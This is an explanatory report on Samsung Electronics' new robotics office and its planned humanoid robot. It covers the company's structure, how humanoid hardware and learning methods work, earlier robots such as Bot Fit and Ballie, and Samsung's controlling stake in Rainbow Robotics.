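# The robotics division behind Samsung Electronics' first humanoid robot

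## Samsung Electronics and what a humanoid robot needs

The Robotics eXperience (RX) Business Office, created in July 2026, is the robotics unit of Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips, phones, televisions and home appliances. At the end of November, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026) that the company had shown its board a prototype of the robot. A humanoid robot has a head, torso, arms and hands roughly like a person's. Samsung plans to show the robot to the public in January 2027 at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Reuters attributed this to one unnamed person, and Samsung declined to comment. Citing industry sources, Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung to unveil precision manufacturing humanoid robot at CES 2027* that the RX office gave the demonstration on 26 November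 at a Samsung research campus in Seoul.

### How the company is built

Samsung Electronics does most of its business through two divisions. The Device eXperience (DX) Division sells finished products, and the Device Solutions (DS) Division makes chips. Jun Young-hyun runs DS. Samsung (2025) announced in November 2025 that Roh Tae-moon, often called "TM Roh" in English, would head DX and serve as co-chief executive with Jun.

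Each division contains "businesses", each of which develops and sells a product line. Samsung (2021) listed five of them when it named the DX Division, and its careers site still shows the same five under slightly different titles. The 2025 figures below come from Samsung's sustainability report (2026), and the early 2026 figures come from its *2026 Interim Business Report* (2026).

| | DX Division | DS Division |
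|---|---|---|
| Head | Roh Tae-moon | Jun Young-hyun |
| Businesses | Mobile eXperience (MX), Visual Display, Digital Appliances, Networks, Health & Medical Equipment | Memory, System LSI (designs logic chips), Foundry (makes chips that other firms design) |
| Revenue, 2025 | 188.0 trillion won | 130.1 trillion won |
| Operating profit, 2025 | 12.9 trillion won | 24.9 trillion won |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 52.7 trillion won | 81.7 trillion won |

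The balance between the two has since shifted much further toward chips. Nam (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics names new heads of memory, mobile businesses* that the company made an operating profit of 107.44 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. Chips brought in 106.5 trillion of it, leaving less than one trillion won for everything else. Samsung has plenty of cash from chips, but its phone and washing machine business needs something new to sell.

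On 20 November 2026, both chief executives gave up their second jobs running the biggest business in their divisions. Roh had run phones and Jun had run memory chips. Samsung said the head of DX would now "concentrate on developing new growth engines, including robotics".

Samsung Research is the DX Division's central laboratory, and its head, Yoon Jang-hyun, is also the division's chief technology officer. The chip business has a separate Semiconductor Research Institute.

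Samsung Electronics also has affiliates, which are other companies in the Samsung group with their own management and, in several cases, their own stock market listing. Samsung SDI makes batteries, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes camera modules and other components. Samsung Electronics owns Samsung Display, which makes screens, and Harman, which makes car electronics and audio equipment, as subsidiaries and counts their sales in its own accounts. A humanoid needs batteries, cameras and motors, so the group looks well placed to build one, though Samsung Electronics does not always buy parts from within the group. Its DX Division buys phone processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, and even some of its phone memory from Micron, a direct competitor of the DS Division.

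### An office is not a division

English-language reports often call the RX unit a division, which overstates its status. Chen (2026), in *Samsung will reportedly reveal its first humanoid robot at CES*, wrote of a "robotics division", and Matei (2026), in *Samsung may unveil its HE and HR next-gen robots at CES 2027*, of the "RX division". The similar abbreviations DX and RX add to the confusion. Samsung uses "division" for DX and DS, which each have tens of trillions of won in quarterly sales. The RX unit's Korean name is *saeop chujinsil*. *Sil* means an office, and *saeop chujin* means roughly "pushing a business forward". The name suits a unit that is still preparing a business, unlike a *saeopbu* such as Memory or MX, which already has products and customers.

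An office's importance at Samsung depends on whom its head reports to. The Memory Business has separate offices for developing DRAM and flash memory, among others, Park (2026) reported for the Korean news site inews24 in *삼성전자, 메모리 개발체제 일원화…시스템LSI '전략마케팅실' 부활*. These are engineering departments, and their heads report to the head of the business. The Business Support Office, by contrast, handles strategy, acquisitions and management reviews for the whole company, and a president runs its four teams. It was a task force until 2025, and *삼성전자, 사업지원실 격상 1년만에 4명 승진…전략·경영진단 인재 중용* (Park, 2026) describes its change into an office as a step up to formal status. Samsung similarly turned a robot task force into a permanent team in December 2021, Lee reported.

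The RX office belongs near the top of this range because it reports directly to a chief executive and Roh heads it. "Division" is still the wrong word for it, since it has no separate line in the company's published results and nobody has reported that it sells anything yet.

### The parts of a humanoid

An actuator is the motor unit that moves a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, while an elbow has to move slowly and with more force, so most actuators contain gears that trade speed for turning force. With a gear ratio of 50 to 1, a motor at 3,000 turns a minute moves the joint at 60 turns a minute with fifty times the turning force, minus losses to friction. A sensor in the unit measures the joint's angle, and a small circuit keeps correcting the motor until the angle is right. Heavy gearing adds friction and stiffness, which make it harder for the robot to detect a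 light touch and make the arm more dangerous to a person who gets in its way.

A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move. An arm with seven can bring the hand to a point at any angle and still leave a choice of where the elbow goes. A five-fingered hand can need about twenty, in a space the size of a person's palm. Some designers put the motors in the forearm and run cables to the fingers, like tendons, which keeps the hand slim, but the cables stretch and wear. Others put a tiny motor at every joint, which gives more direct control but limits the hand's strength. Samsung appears to have chosen small motors at the joints. Kim reports that an actuator drives each finger joint directly, and The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026) reports 20 motors per hand.

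A humanoid also needs several kinds of sensor. Cameras find objects. An inertial sensor, like the one that detects a phone's orientation, measures tilt and acceleration to help the robot balance. Force sensors in the wrists and ankles measure load. Touch sensors in the fingertips matter most during grasping, when the hand covers the object and the cameras can't see it properly.

The battery limits how long a humanoid robot can work. A robot that draws 500 watts on average empties a one-kilowatt-hour pack in two hours. A bigger pack adds weight, which takes more energy to carry. The usual solution is to swap packs, and the Samsung robot reportedly has two, so that it can change one while the other keeps it running.

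The software that controls this hardware has to handle both walking and manipulation. To keep the body from tipping over as it walks, the software must set where each foot lands and how hard each joint pushes. It must also account for the arms, since lifting a box moves the centre of gravity forward and the hips and ankles have to compensate. Engineers call this combined problem whole-body control. Manipulation means grasping, turning and placing objects. For this, the software must determine where an object is, how to hold it and how hard to squeeze, then keep adjusting as the object moves. The Korea Daily describes one such task, screwing in a lightbulb, which Samsung reportedly plans to show at CES. The hand must grip the bulb firmly enough to stop it slipping without breaking the glass, while the wrist and fingers turn it along the thread of the socket.

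### How robots learn to move

Programmers can write out a robot's every motion by hand. This works very well for a welding arm that repeats one path for years, but badly when objects lie in a different place each time. Most humanoid developers therefore train neural networks to produce the motions, and there are two main ways to do this.

In imitation learning, people show the robot what to do. To teach it to take a screw from a tray and put it in a hole, for example, an operator steers the robot's arm through the task two hundred times while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Training then adjusts a neural network until the movement it outputs for each recorded image is as close as possible to the operator's. The method's weakness is that the robot can drift away from the recorded movements. If its hand ends up a centimetre to the left of anywhere the operator's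 hand went, the network has no example of how to recover, so its next movement is likely to be worse and the errors accumulate.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrations with trial and error and a numerical reward. A robot learning to walk might earn points for every metre forward and lose many for a fall. Early attempts go badly, and a real robot would break long before it improved, so developers do most of this training in simulation. With 4,000 simulated robots running side by side at normal speed, one hour of computing gives 4,000 hours of practice, or more than five months. Developers also vary floor friction and limb weight between the simulated robots so that the result does not depend on one exact set of conditions. However, the method is limited by the simulator's accuracy, and a network can learn to exploit simulated physics that does not match the real world.

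Kim writes that Samsung trains the robot by combining imitation of human movement with repeated practice in virtual environments. In November 2026, the company promoted the head of the RX office's physical AI lab for work on walking, whole-body control and reinforcement learning, according to Park (2026) in *삼성전자 DX 인사 키워드는 '체질전환'…로봇·AI 인재 전진 배치*.

A robot foundation model is a large network that developers train on data from many tasks, and often from many different robots, in the hope that skills carry over. It usually takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. If the training data include one robot folding towels and another stacking cups, a good model should be able to put a cup on a towel even though no robot in the data did so, or at least learn to do it from twenty demonstrations where a new network would need hundreds. Developers often train the model with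 imitation learning first, and can then improve it with reinforcement learning.

### Why hands and data now matter more than legs

Wheels work well on flat floors, which many factories have. At CES 2026, LG Electronics, Samsung's rival in home appliances, showed a wheeled robot that could fold laundry, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026). It was slow, but it didn't need legs for the task. A robot with excellent legs but no useful hands could do little more than patrol.

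Walking is also easier to simulate than handling objects. The feet and the floor are both fairly rigid, and simulators model their contact well enough for the result to transfer to a real machine. Simulators are much less accurate for a hand turning a screw, which involves several soft fingertips, slight slipping and a metal thread with tolerances of a fraction of a millimetre. Small errors in friction are enough to ruin the motion.

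NVIDIA and Panasonic recently presented T-Rex, an AI model for robots, at the Conference on Robot Learning. It did well overall but scored relatively low on installing a lightbulb, which The Korea Daily attributes to the difficulty of lining the bulb up with the socket. One model's low score is limited evidence, but it is also consistent with the view that contact between fingers and objects is the hard part.

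The problem is harder in factories, where owners want almost no failures. Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab at the RX office, said in September 2026 that a factory owner would laugh at a robot with a 99% success rate and would want 99.99%. "This is a very punishing kind of game," he added, in remarks carried by The Express Tribune. A robot that places one part every ten seconds makes 360 attempts an hour. At a 99% success rate, it fails between three and four times an hour, and someone has to step in each time, whereas at 99.99% it fails about once in 28 hours. Longer jobs fail more often, since a job with ten steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds only about 90% of the time.

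How much a humanoid robot's hands matter depends on what a company wants it to do. Plenty of useful work needs only a crude hand. At CES 2026, Hyundai Motor Group had its Atlas humanoid carry heavy car parts, a job in which strength and balance matter more than fingertips. But Samsung makes phones, and assembling a phone means picking up very small components, turning them the right way round and fitting them into tight spaces. The case for Samsung putting hands first therefore seems strong.

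Better hands would not be enough, because a neural network still has to learn to use them. Chatbot developers could start with text already on the internet. Video of people working is also plentiful, but it does not record how hard they pressed, and human hands differ from robot hands. Operators therefore have to record demonstrations to supply the missing data. At one demonstration a minute, an operator records 480 in an eight-hour shift, so 100,000 demonstrations take more than 200 shifts. A new hand design can make some of those recordings obsolete.

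Park (2026), in *삼성전자, 로봇 추격전 시동…첫 무대는 'CES 2027'*, reported the day after Samsung announced the RX office that the company intends to put humanoids on production lines in its own plants that have little automation so far, and to gather data from the work. This plan is somewhat circular, since a robot needs data from the line to become competent, but has to be fairly competent before a plant manager will allow it on a working line. That is presumably one reason Samsung also plans a "data factory" in the city of Gumi, where people and robots perform tasks in order to record them and mistakes don't delay production.

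## Samsung's consumer robots and first robot team, from 2019

Before it turned to factory humanoids, Samsung spent years developing robots for homes, shops and people who had trouble walking. It showed most of these robots at CES.

| Robot | First showing | Purpose | Promised launch | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS, later Bot Fit | CES 2019 | Hip-worn walking aid | 2021, then 2022 and 2023 | Sales to gyms from 2024 |
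| Bot Care | CES 2019 | Health checks and reminders | None | Prototype |
| Bot Chef | By CES 2020 | Help with cooking | None | Prototype |
| Ballie | CES 2020 | Rolling home assistant | 2025 | Shelved by January 2026 |
| Bot Handy | CES 2021 | Tidying and dishes | None | Prototype |

### The Bot prototypes

Samsung demonstrated Bot Care, a robot meant to help older people manage their own health, at a show on 7 January 2019 (Samsung, 2019). It could measure blood pressure, heart rate, breathing and sleep, according to ChannelNews' *Bot Fit*. Robotics & Automation News' *Samsung presents range of robotic solutions* (2019) describes other Samsung robots at the show, including an air purifier that drove itself to wherever the air was worst and Bot Retail, which guided shoppers to products, took payment and carried food on shelves on its back. At CES 2020, Samsung demonstrated Bot Chef, a robot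 arm that helped a person prepare food.

Bot Handy was the most ambitious of these machines. Samsung (2021) wrote that it would recognise household objects, work out what they were made of and grip each with the right amount of force, so that it could clear up a messy room or sort the dishes after a meal. The humanoid's developers are still working on this manipulation problem. Samsung noted in footnotes that neither Bot Handy nor an updated Bot Care was for sale, and that it had demonstrated their functions "in test settings". In the same announcement, Samsung said that a robot vacuum cleaner, the JetBot 90 AI+, would launch in the US in the first half of 2021. The JetBot used laser ranging and 3D sensors to steer around cables, and Samsung later sold it.

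### From GEMS to Bot Fit

The Gait Enhancing and Motivating System (GEMS) is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person straps on. The hip version runs from the waist to the thighs. Samsung presented GEMS in 2019 as an aid for people who had trouble walking, running or standing up. A year later, it was also trying the device for exercise. In the CES 2020 keynote, reproduced in Ohio State University's *Samsung Electronics Declares “Age of Experience” at CES 2020*, a presenter led a workout that combined GEMS with augmented-reality glasses, which let the wearer follow a virtual trainer or simulate climbing a mountain or walking underwater.

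In June 2021 Samsung officials said the company would start selling its wearable healthcare robot that year, according to KED Global's *Samsung Electronics to market wearable robot for healthcare by year-end*. They expected it to sell for 5 to 10 million won ($4,500 to $8,950), and Samsung had already tested it in a nursing home in Yongin, south of Seoul. Samsung did not launch it that year and then missed a planned release in 2022, according to SamMobile (2024), and another at the end of 2023. By then the device had the code name EX1. It was named Bot Fit in November 2023.

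The first sales, in 2024, were to businesses. Daum's *Samsung drops hints about release of robotic exoskeleton Bot Fit*, a Korea JoongAng Daily article from that autumn, reports that hotel gyms and pilates centres bought the first batches. It also describes a manual for a consumer model that appeared briefly on Samsung's website that September. Although Samsung had started with a device for people who struggled to walk, the manual limited this model to people over 14 who could walk without difficulty, and barred anyone who needed a mobility aid or another person's help.

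Samsung then seemed ready to sell Bot Fit to consumers. KED Global's *Samsung to unveil its first wearable robot Bot Fit by end-October* (2024) reported that people familiar with the plans expected a release by the end of October 2024 at about 3 million won. The robot would have an "Aqua" mode that resisted each step and a "Booster" mode that helped users take longer, faster strides. The consumer release seems never to have happened. In July 2026, Shaik's *Samsung creates a dedicated robotics division for future growth* said that GEMS "was never launched", which appears right for the consumer market but overlooks the release to gyms.

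### How a hip-worn walking aid works

*Exercise with a wearable hip-assist robot improved physical function and walking efficiency* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a trial of EX1, contains the fullest public description of the hardware. The device weighs 2.1 kilograms. The actuator at each hip contains a motor, an angle sensor and a controller, and a frame carries its force to the thigh. A pack at the waist holds the processor, the battery and a motion sensor. The actuators are "backdrivable", meaning the wearer can move the joint by hand or leg with little resistance from the gears.

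The hard part is timing. A push that arrives too early or too late works against the leg, and people change speed all the time. Samsung's method, delayed output feedback control, uses the wearer's own recent movement as the clock. In simplified form:

τ(t) = κ × [θ_right(t − Δ) − θ_left(t − Δ)]

Here θ is the angle of each hip, larger when the thigh is further forward, Δ is a short delay and κ sets the strength. The motors apply the torque τ (turning force) backward on the right thigh and forward on the left. At 120 steps a minute, a full stride of two steps lasts one second. The difference between the hip angles is largest when the right leg is furthest forward. A quarter of a second later, the right leg is moving backward at its fastest and the left leg is swinging forward. With a delay of a quarter of a second, the motors therefore push hardest when each leg is already moving in the direction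 of the push, and the device assists. If κ is negative, the motors push the opposite way and the device resists.

This way, the controller doesn't have to recognise heel strikes or predict the next step. When the wearer stands still with both legs together, the difference is zero, so the motors stop pushing. Lee and colleagues write that the assistance follows changes in gait without new settings.

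EX1 can supply a modest torque of about 12 newton-metres, roughly the turning force of a 1.2-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre bar. The older adults in the trial produced a peak of about 52 newton-metres when extending the hip, so the motor could add nearly a quarter of that. More torque would not necessarily help, because levels above 10 newton-metres could make weaker wearers unsteady, and some found them uncomfortable.

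### What the trials found

Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people, averaging about 76 years old, to exercise with or without EX1. Both groups did the same kinds of exercise, including stairs and obstacles, in 18 one-hour sessions over six weeks. The researchers then tested everyone without the device, so the results reflect training rather than help from the motors.

| | With EX1 | Without EX1 |
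|---|---|---|
| Walking speed before | 1.18 m/s | 1.17 m/s |
| Walking speed after six weeks | 1.35 m/s | 1.26 m/s |
| Walking speed three months later | 1.32 m/s | 1.22 m/s |
| Cut in energy cost of walking after six weeks | 24.9% | 10.6% |
| Cut in energy cost three months later | 22.7% | 5.5% |

These are good results for a walking aid, especially those from three months later. But the participants knew whether they were wearing a robot, which may have affected how hard they tried, and nobody tracked their activity outside the sessions. Some of the authors worked for Samsung's robot team. Several participants also wanted changes to the weight, noise and design.

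The evidence for Bot Fit as a fitness product is weaker. *Effect of Programed Walking Exercise Using Bot Fit in Younger Adults* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that divided 45 healthy adults into three groups of 15. Two groups walked with Bot Fit, which alternated between resisting and assisting them, and the third walked without it. The hamstrings of both robot groups became stronger over six weeks, while the control group had no significant gain. However, the differences in strength between the three groups were not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that Bot Fit builds more strength than ordinary walking. There is better evidence that Bot Fit reduced the effort some back and thigh muscles needed during walking, which fell more in the robot groups than in the control group.

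In Touch with Science's *Wearable robot can tune your workout* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which 22 healthy adults walked for 20 minutes at the same pace with the robot resisting, with it assisting and without it. Resistance raised their heart rates by about 13 beats a minute compared with unaided walking, and assistance lowered them by about 4. Walking faster or uphill also raises heart rate. Using the robot had no clear benefit over an ordinary walk for blood sugar after a chocolate bar. Samsung supplied the device and paid for the study.

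It is unclear whether Bot Fit gets inactive people to exercise. In *Wearable Hip Exoskeleton–Assisted Walking on Exercise Continuation Intention and Perceived Benefits*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) had 60 young adults walk a 1.9-kilometre campus route with and without a Bot Fit Pro. On average, participants were keener to continue exercising after the robot walk, but the improvement was significant only among those who already exercised at least three times a week.

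### Ballie, the rolling home robot

Samsung introduced Ballie at CES 2020 as a small ball that would follow its owner around the house and control other devices. A redesigned version appeared at CES 2024 with a built-in projector and closer links to SmartThings, Samsung's smart home system, according to iPhone in Canada's *Samsung Pulls the Plug on Ballie Robot* (2026). Samsung planned to have it converse using the company's own AI model, Gauss.

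Some press reports expected Ballie to launch in 2024. At CES 2025, Samsung promised a launch in the first half of that year, according to heise online's *Samsung indefinitely shelves robot Ballie*. Samsung then targeted a summer launch in the United States and opened a web page where people could sign up for news. It missed that target, and late in the year it postponed the launch without giving a new date. Ballie did not appear at CES in January 2026.

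Bloomberg then reported that Samsung had shelved Ballie indefinitely. In a statement, Samsung called the robot an "active innovation platform" and said that years of testing still provided insights for smart homes, background AI and privacy. SamMobile (2026) pointed out that Samsung had not said it was cancelling the product. By February, the sign-up page redirected visitors to Samsung's page for ordinary projectors (SamMobile, 2026).

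Samsung has not explained what went wrong. One likely difficulty is that Ballie had no arms and could not pick anything up. It could project a film, answer a question or switch on a lamp, but a projector, a phone and a smart speaker can do those things without moving around, so buyers would have had to find Ballie's mobility worth the extra cost.

### The robot business team, 2021 to 2024

Samsung started a 12-member task force in early 2021 to turn its robots into products. That August, Lee Jae-yong, then vice chairman and now chairman, announced that Samsung would invest 240 trillion won over three years in chips, biotechnology, communications, AI and robots. Reports of the pledge give no separate figure for robots. At an assumed 200 million won per person a year, the 130-person team that followed would have cost 26 billion won a year, or about 0.03% of the pledge's annual average.

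The task force became the DX Division's permanent robot business team in December 2021, though some later articles give later dates. KED Global dates the team to 2022, and Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics Strengthens Robot Business Fully... Becomes Largest Shareholder of Rainbow Robotics*, from the end of 2024, dates it to 2023. December 2021 is much better supported, since Lee reported the change that month and the team was already recruiting in spring 2022.

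By May 2022 the team had about 130 staff and planned to have around 260 by the end of the year, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung Electronics to Double Robot Business Team Workforce by Year-End*. It advertised 19 kinds of job, from mechanical design to overseas sales. It also wanted specialists in clinical research, because Samsung still intended GEMS to be a medical product. The team struggled to fill the posts from inside the company. One source said employees worried about how a new department would affect their performance reviews. Although the team's purpose was to start a new business, it had too few people to set up a proper group for planning one.

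Bot Fit, or at least some of its staff, later moved to a different part of the company. The 2024 trial paper lists its Samsung authors under a "Bot Fit T/F" (task force) within a "New Biz T/F". Asia Economy's *Samsung's 'Super-Gap Strategy'... Establishes New Business Development Control Tower* reported that the DX Division had a new business task force under Baek Jong-su by December 2023. This is probably the same group as the "New Biz T/F", though the similar names alone don't prove it.

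Samsung broke up the robot business team in May 2024, less than two and a half years after making it permanent. It moved its research and development staff under the division's chief technology officer, according to Sammy Fans' *Robotics* (2024), which cites the Korean newspaper Chosun. A Samsung representative said that the team had finished developing Bot Fit and that the change would strengthen the robotics business.

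Some evidence supports that explanation. Samsung stopped its research on self-driving cars in the same month and moved those developers into robotics, according to AutoTechInsight's *Samsung halts autonomous vehicle research*. In September Han Jong-hee, then head of the DX Division, named robots as one of four areas for growth. Samsung was therefore still pursuing robots, but it had closed the unit responsible for selling them before its first robot had a consumer launch date, and had sent the engineers back to research. At the end of 2024 it created another robot unit, the Future Robotics Office, this time under the chief executive.

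### Does Samsung show robots and not ship them?

After Ballie disappeared, SamMobile (2026) called this a trend and compared the robot to Galaxy Home, a smart speaker that Samsung announced in 2018 and never put on sale. Samsung has continued to show new machines. In September 2026, *Did Samsung just make the cutest robot dog yet?* (Edwards, 2026) described Lassie, a Samsung robot dog with a knitted suit and swappable legs.

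The criticism is fairest for Ballie, because Samsung gave release dates and invited people to register but never delivered the robot. It is less fair for Bot Care and Bot Handy. Electronics companies often bring experiments to CES, and Samsung stated that these two were not for sale, though only in a footnote that was easy to miss. The criticism is partly fair for the walking aid. Samsung missed three launch dates and changed the intended users, but customers did buy it, and researchers were still testing it in 2026.

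Samsung's robot vacuums also count in its favour, although they are a much easier product because they work on the floor, do one job and don't need hands. Among the more ambitious robots in the table, only Bot Fit was ever sold, five years after it first appeared at CES. That is a poor record to set against any estimate of when a humanoid shown at CES 2027 might go on sale. It is less relevant to whether Samsung can use one in its own factories, where it can accept a machine that isn't ready for retail sale.

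### What passed to the RX office

Samsung said in July 2026 that the RX office would bring together the robot skills and technology built up across the company (Lim, 2026). Samsung is also gathering its robotics staff at its research campus in Seoul (Financial News, 2026). Engineers from the old robot business team could well be among them, because Samsung kept their group in research after 2024.

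No public account identifies a person, patent or product from GEMS, Bot Fit, the Bot prototypes or Ballie that has moved to the office. Shaik suggests only that Samsung "could now move" the GEMS work there. Bot Fit gave Samsung experience with light, backdrivable actuators and with machines that touch people, which is relevant to building a humanoid. But its two motors assist a person who is already balancing and deciding where to step, and a humanoid has to do both itself.

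Engineers with some of the early expertise left Samsung and founded WIRobotics, which by October 2024 was selling its own walking-assistance robot for 3.19 million won. The paper on the EX1 trial lists authors from both WIRobotics and Samsung's robot business team.

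## Rainbow Robotics and other robotics investments, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, while its own robot team was still trying to get Bot Fit ready for sale, Samsung Electronics bought a stake in Rainbow Robotics, a small Korean company whose founders had built the country's first walking humanoid. At the end of 2024, Samsung announced that it was becoming Rainbow's largest shareholder. Rainbow is by far the biggest robot investment Samsung has announced, and it has become slightly awkward because Samsung is now developing its own humanoid.

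### From HUBO to factory arms

HUBO came out of a laboratory at KAIST, a science and technology university in Daejeon. Oh Jun-ho, who later co-founded Rainbow, and his team showed the first version in 2004. HUBO 2 followed in 2009 and DRC-HUBO+ in 2015, according to Jin of ZDNet Korea. DRC-HUBO+ won the final of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by a US military research agency. It finished all eight tasks, which included driving a car, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs, in under 45 minutes. Wheels in its lower legs let it kneel and roll across flat ground, which was faster than walking and much less likely to end in a fall.

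The HUBO researchers founded Rainbow in 2011. It listed on KOSDAQ, the Korean market for smaller and younger companies, in February 2021. Asia Economy reported that its customers have included Google, the US Naval Research Laboratory and the Korean arms maker LIG Nex1.

Few people were buying walking humanoids, so Rainbow built its business on collaborative robots, or cobots, which are arms that can work beside a person without a safety cage. A typical cobot calculates how much turning force each joint should need for a movement and compares that with the force the motors are producing. If the two differ by more than a set margin, the arm stops because it has probably hit something. Cobots are slower than caged industrial arms and lift less, but a factory can put one next to a worker on an existing line. They also use much the same joint hardware as a humanoid's arm.

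In 2024 Rainbow launched the RB-Y1, which has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base. Each arm has seven degrees of freedom and ends in a two-fingered gripper. Rainbow had sold 130 RB-Y1s by December 2025, according to a ZDNet Korea headline listed with Jin (2026), *'삼성 로봇' 레인보우로보틱스, 4개 사업부로 쪼갰다…매출 확대 속도*. Buyers have used the RB-Y1 for research. Rainbow is designing its successor, the RB-Y2, for factory work and plans to launch it in 2027.

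Rainbow has not released a notable two-legged humanoid since 2015. A robot industry source told Jin in November 2026 that the company has no plans to sell one for now but is still researching walking in private. The source doubted that the legged robots people admire at shows would impress anyone in a factory, because someone there has to deal with them when they fall over.

There are strong engineering reasons to use wheels instead of legs. A wheeled robot stays upright when its power is cut, uses no energy to stand still and gives its arms a steadier base for precise work. It is also easier to certify as safe, and without leg joints it costs less to build and maintain. Legs are more useful where there are stairs, raised thresholds or gaps too narrow for a wheeled base.

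### Growing sales, continuing losses

Rainbow's sales are growing quickly, but it still loses money. The figures below come from Jin (2026), *레인보우로보틱스, 3분기 매출 30%↑...영업손실 2.5배 확대*. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

| Billion won | First nine months of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 21.1 | 35.3 |
| of which in South Korea | 16.6 | 28.8 |
| of which exports | 4.5 | 6.5 |
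| Operating loss | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The loss grew more slowly than sales, so it fell from about 20% of revenue to 15%. In the third quarter, however, the operating loss more than doubled, from 0.7 billion won to 1.8 billion, even though revenue rose 30% to 13.9 billion. Rainbow's operating loss for all of 2025 was 2.48 billion won, less than it had lost in the first nine months, so it must have made an operating profit of about 1.7 billion won in the fourth quarter.

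Mobile humanoids (the RB-Y line) brought in 29.8% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and cobots 22.1%, both lower shares than in 2025. The category of other robots grew fastest, reaching 41.6% of revenue. Jin presumes that it covers four-legged robots and system integration (designing and installing complete automated lines for customers).

Rainbow reorganised in mid-2026 into four units, for arms, mobile robots, four-legged robots and system integration. An industry source told Jin that the aim was to produce revenue quickly. Rainbow developed a four-legged military robot with Hyundai Rotem, a maker of tanks and trains, in 2024, but no large order followed. The company has opened a new headquarters with a factory in Sejong, and an AI laboratory in Pangyo, south of Seoul. The laboratory is working on imitation learning and robot foundation models for two-armed robots.

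At its early 2026 rate, Samsung Electronics takes in as much revenue in a little over half an hour as Rainbow did in nine months.

### How Samsung built up its 35%

Samsung bought its holding in three steps.

| | Stake bought | Price paid | Price per share | Implied value of Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | about 10.2% | 59.0 billion won | 30,400 won | about 580 billion won |
| March 2023 | about 4.8% | 27.8 billion won | 30,400 won | about 580 billion won |
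| Option, announced 31 December 2024 | 20.29% | 267.4 billion won | about 67,900 won | about 1,320 billion won |

The company's implied value is the price paid divided by the share acquired. For the last purchase, 267.4 billion won divided by 0.2029 gives about 1,318 billion won.

In January 2023 Samsung paid Rainbow Robotics 59 billion won for 1,940,200 newly issued shares. The price implied that the company was worth 580 billion won including that investment, or roughly 520 billion won before it. In March Samsung bought another 913,936 shares from existing holders at the same price per share, raising its stake to 14.99%. The stake had fallen to 14.71% by the end of 2024, presumably because Rainbow had issued more shares.

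The March deal also gave Samsung a call option, the right to buy more shares later from Rainbow's main shareholders on terms agreed in advance. Exercising it in full would have raised Samsung's stake to just under 60%. Samsung could wait to see how Rainbow performed, then buy below the market price if it did well, or leave the option unused and lose no more than it had already invested if it did badly.

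Rainbow's shares had risen to around 163,000 won by the end of 2024, and the option let Samsung buy at less than half that price. Samsung used a little under half of the option, paying 267.4 billion won for shares worth about 640 billion won on the market, and raised its holding to 35%. The difference was a cost to the shareholders who had granted the option, many of them from Rainbow's founding group, not to Rainbow.

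Samsung has paid about 354 billion won in total, but only the first 59 billion went to Rainbow Robotics. The rest went to shareholders who sold their shares. Headlines about Samsung "investing" hundreds of billions in Rainbow can make the company seem much better funded than it is.

The shares have risen much further since. *급락장 뚫고 코스닥 시총 2위···레인보우로보틱스 상승 동력은* (Noh, 2026) reports that they passed 500,000 won in late November 2026, making Rainbow the second most valuable company on KOSDAQ. They had gained 43% in 14 trading days after hitting their lowest price in a year. At 500,000 won a share, and with about 19.4 million shares as at the end of 2024, the company would be worth 9.7 trillion won, roughly 200 times its sales over the past four quarters. Samsung's 35% would be worth about 3.4 trillion won, nearly ten times what it paid.

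That price reflects hopes for the future more than current business. Noh attributes the rise partly to expectations of closer cooperation with Samsung and of robot mass production ahead of CES 2027, but warns that Rainbow still has to produce results to match.

### How 35% can make a subsidiary

Samsung said it would treat Rainbow as a subsidiary, although it owns just over a third of Rainbow's shares. In everyday use and under Korea's Commercial Act, a subsidiary is a company in which the parent owns more than half the shares, but under accounting rules it is a company the parent controls.

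Under the international standard that Korean listed companies follow, a company controls another if it has power over the decisions that matter most to the other company's results, gains or loses money depending on those results, and can use its power to affect them. A company that owns more than half of another's shares normally controls it, but a smaller stake can be enough when the other shares are spread among many owners who do not act together.

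One reason is that many small shareholders never vote. Ordinary resolutions pass with a majority of the votes cast, so Samsung can pass them with its 35% alone whenever turnout is below 70%. Larger changes, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles, need two-thirds of the votes cast. Samsung can block these even if every shareholder votes, because it holds more than a third of all the shares.

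The standard also takes account of options that a company could realistically use to gain more votes. An investor with 35% and the right to buy a majority is in a much stronger position than one with 35% alone.

Once Rainbow counts as a subsidiary, Samsung includes all of Rainbow's revenue and costs in the group accounts, not just 35% of them. A separate line assigns the other owners their 65% of the profit or loss. Samsung excludes sales between the two companies because they are internal to the group. Consolidation does not give Samsung ownership of the remaining shares, or a right to take Rainbow's cash or technology without paying for it.

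### Two tracks after July 2026

When Samsung raised its stake in Rainbow, the two companies set up a "Synergy Council" to work on technology, strategy and overseas demand. Samsung planned to use Rainbow's cobots, two-armed robots and self-driving carts in its own manufacturing and logistics. It also put Oh Jun-ho in charge of its new Future Robotics Office, which would develop humanoids and other advanced robots. According to Asiae's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Core Technology for Humanoid Robots... LG Targets Commercial Market*, the office would draw on Rainbow's technology for both hardware and software, while a robot centre at Samsung Research concentrated on software. The article also suggested that Rainbow could help with new versions of Ballie and Bot Fit, though this now looks doubtful for Ballie.

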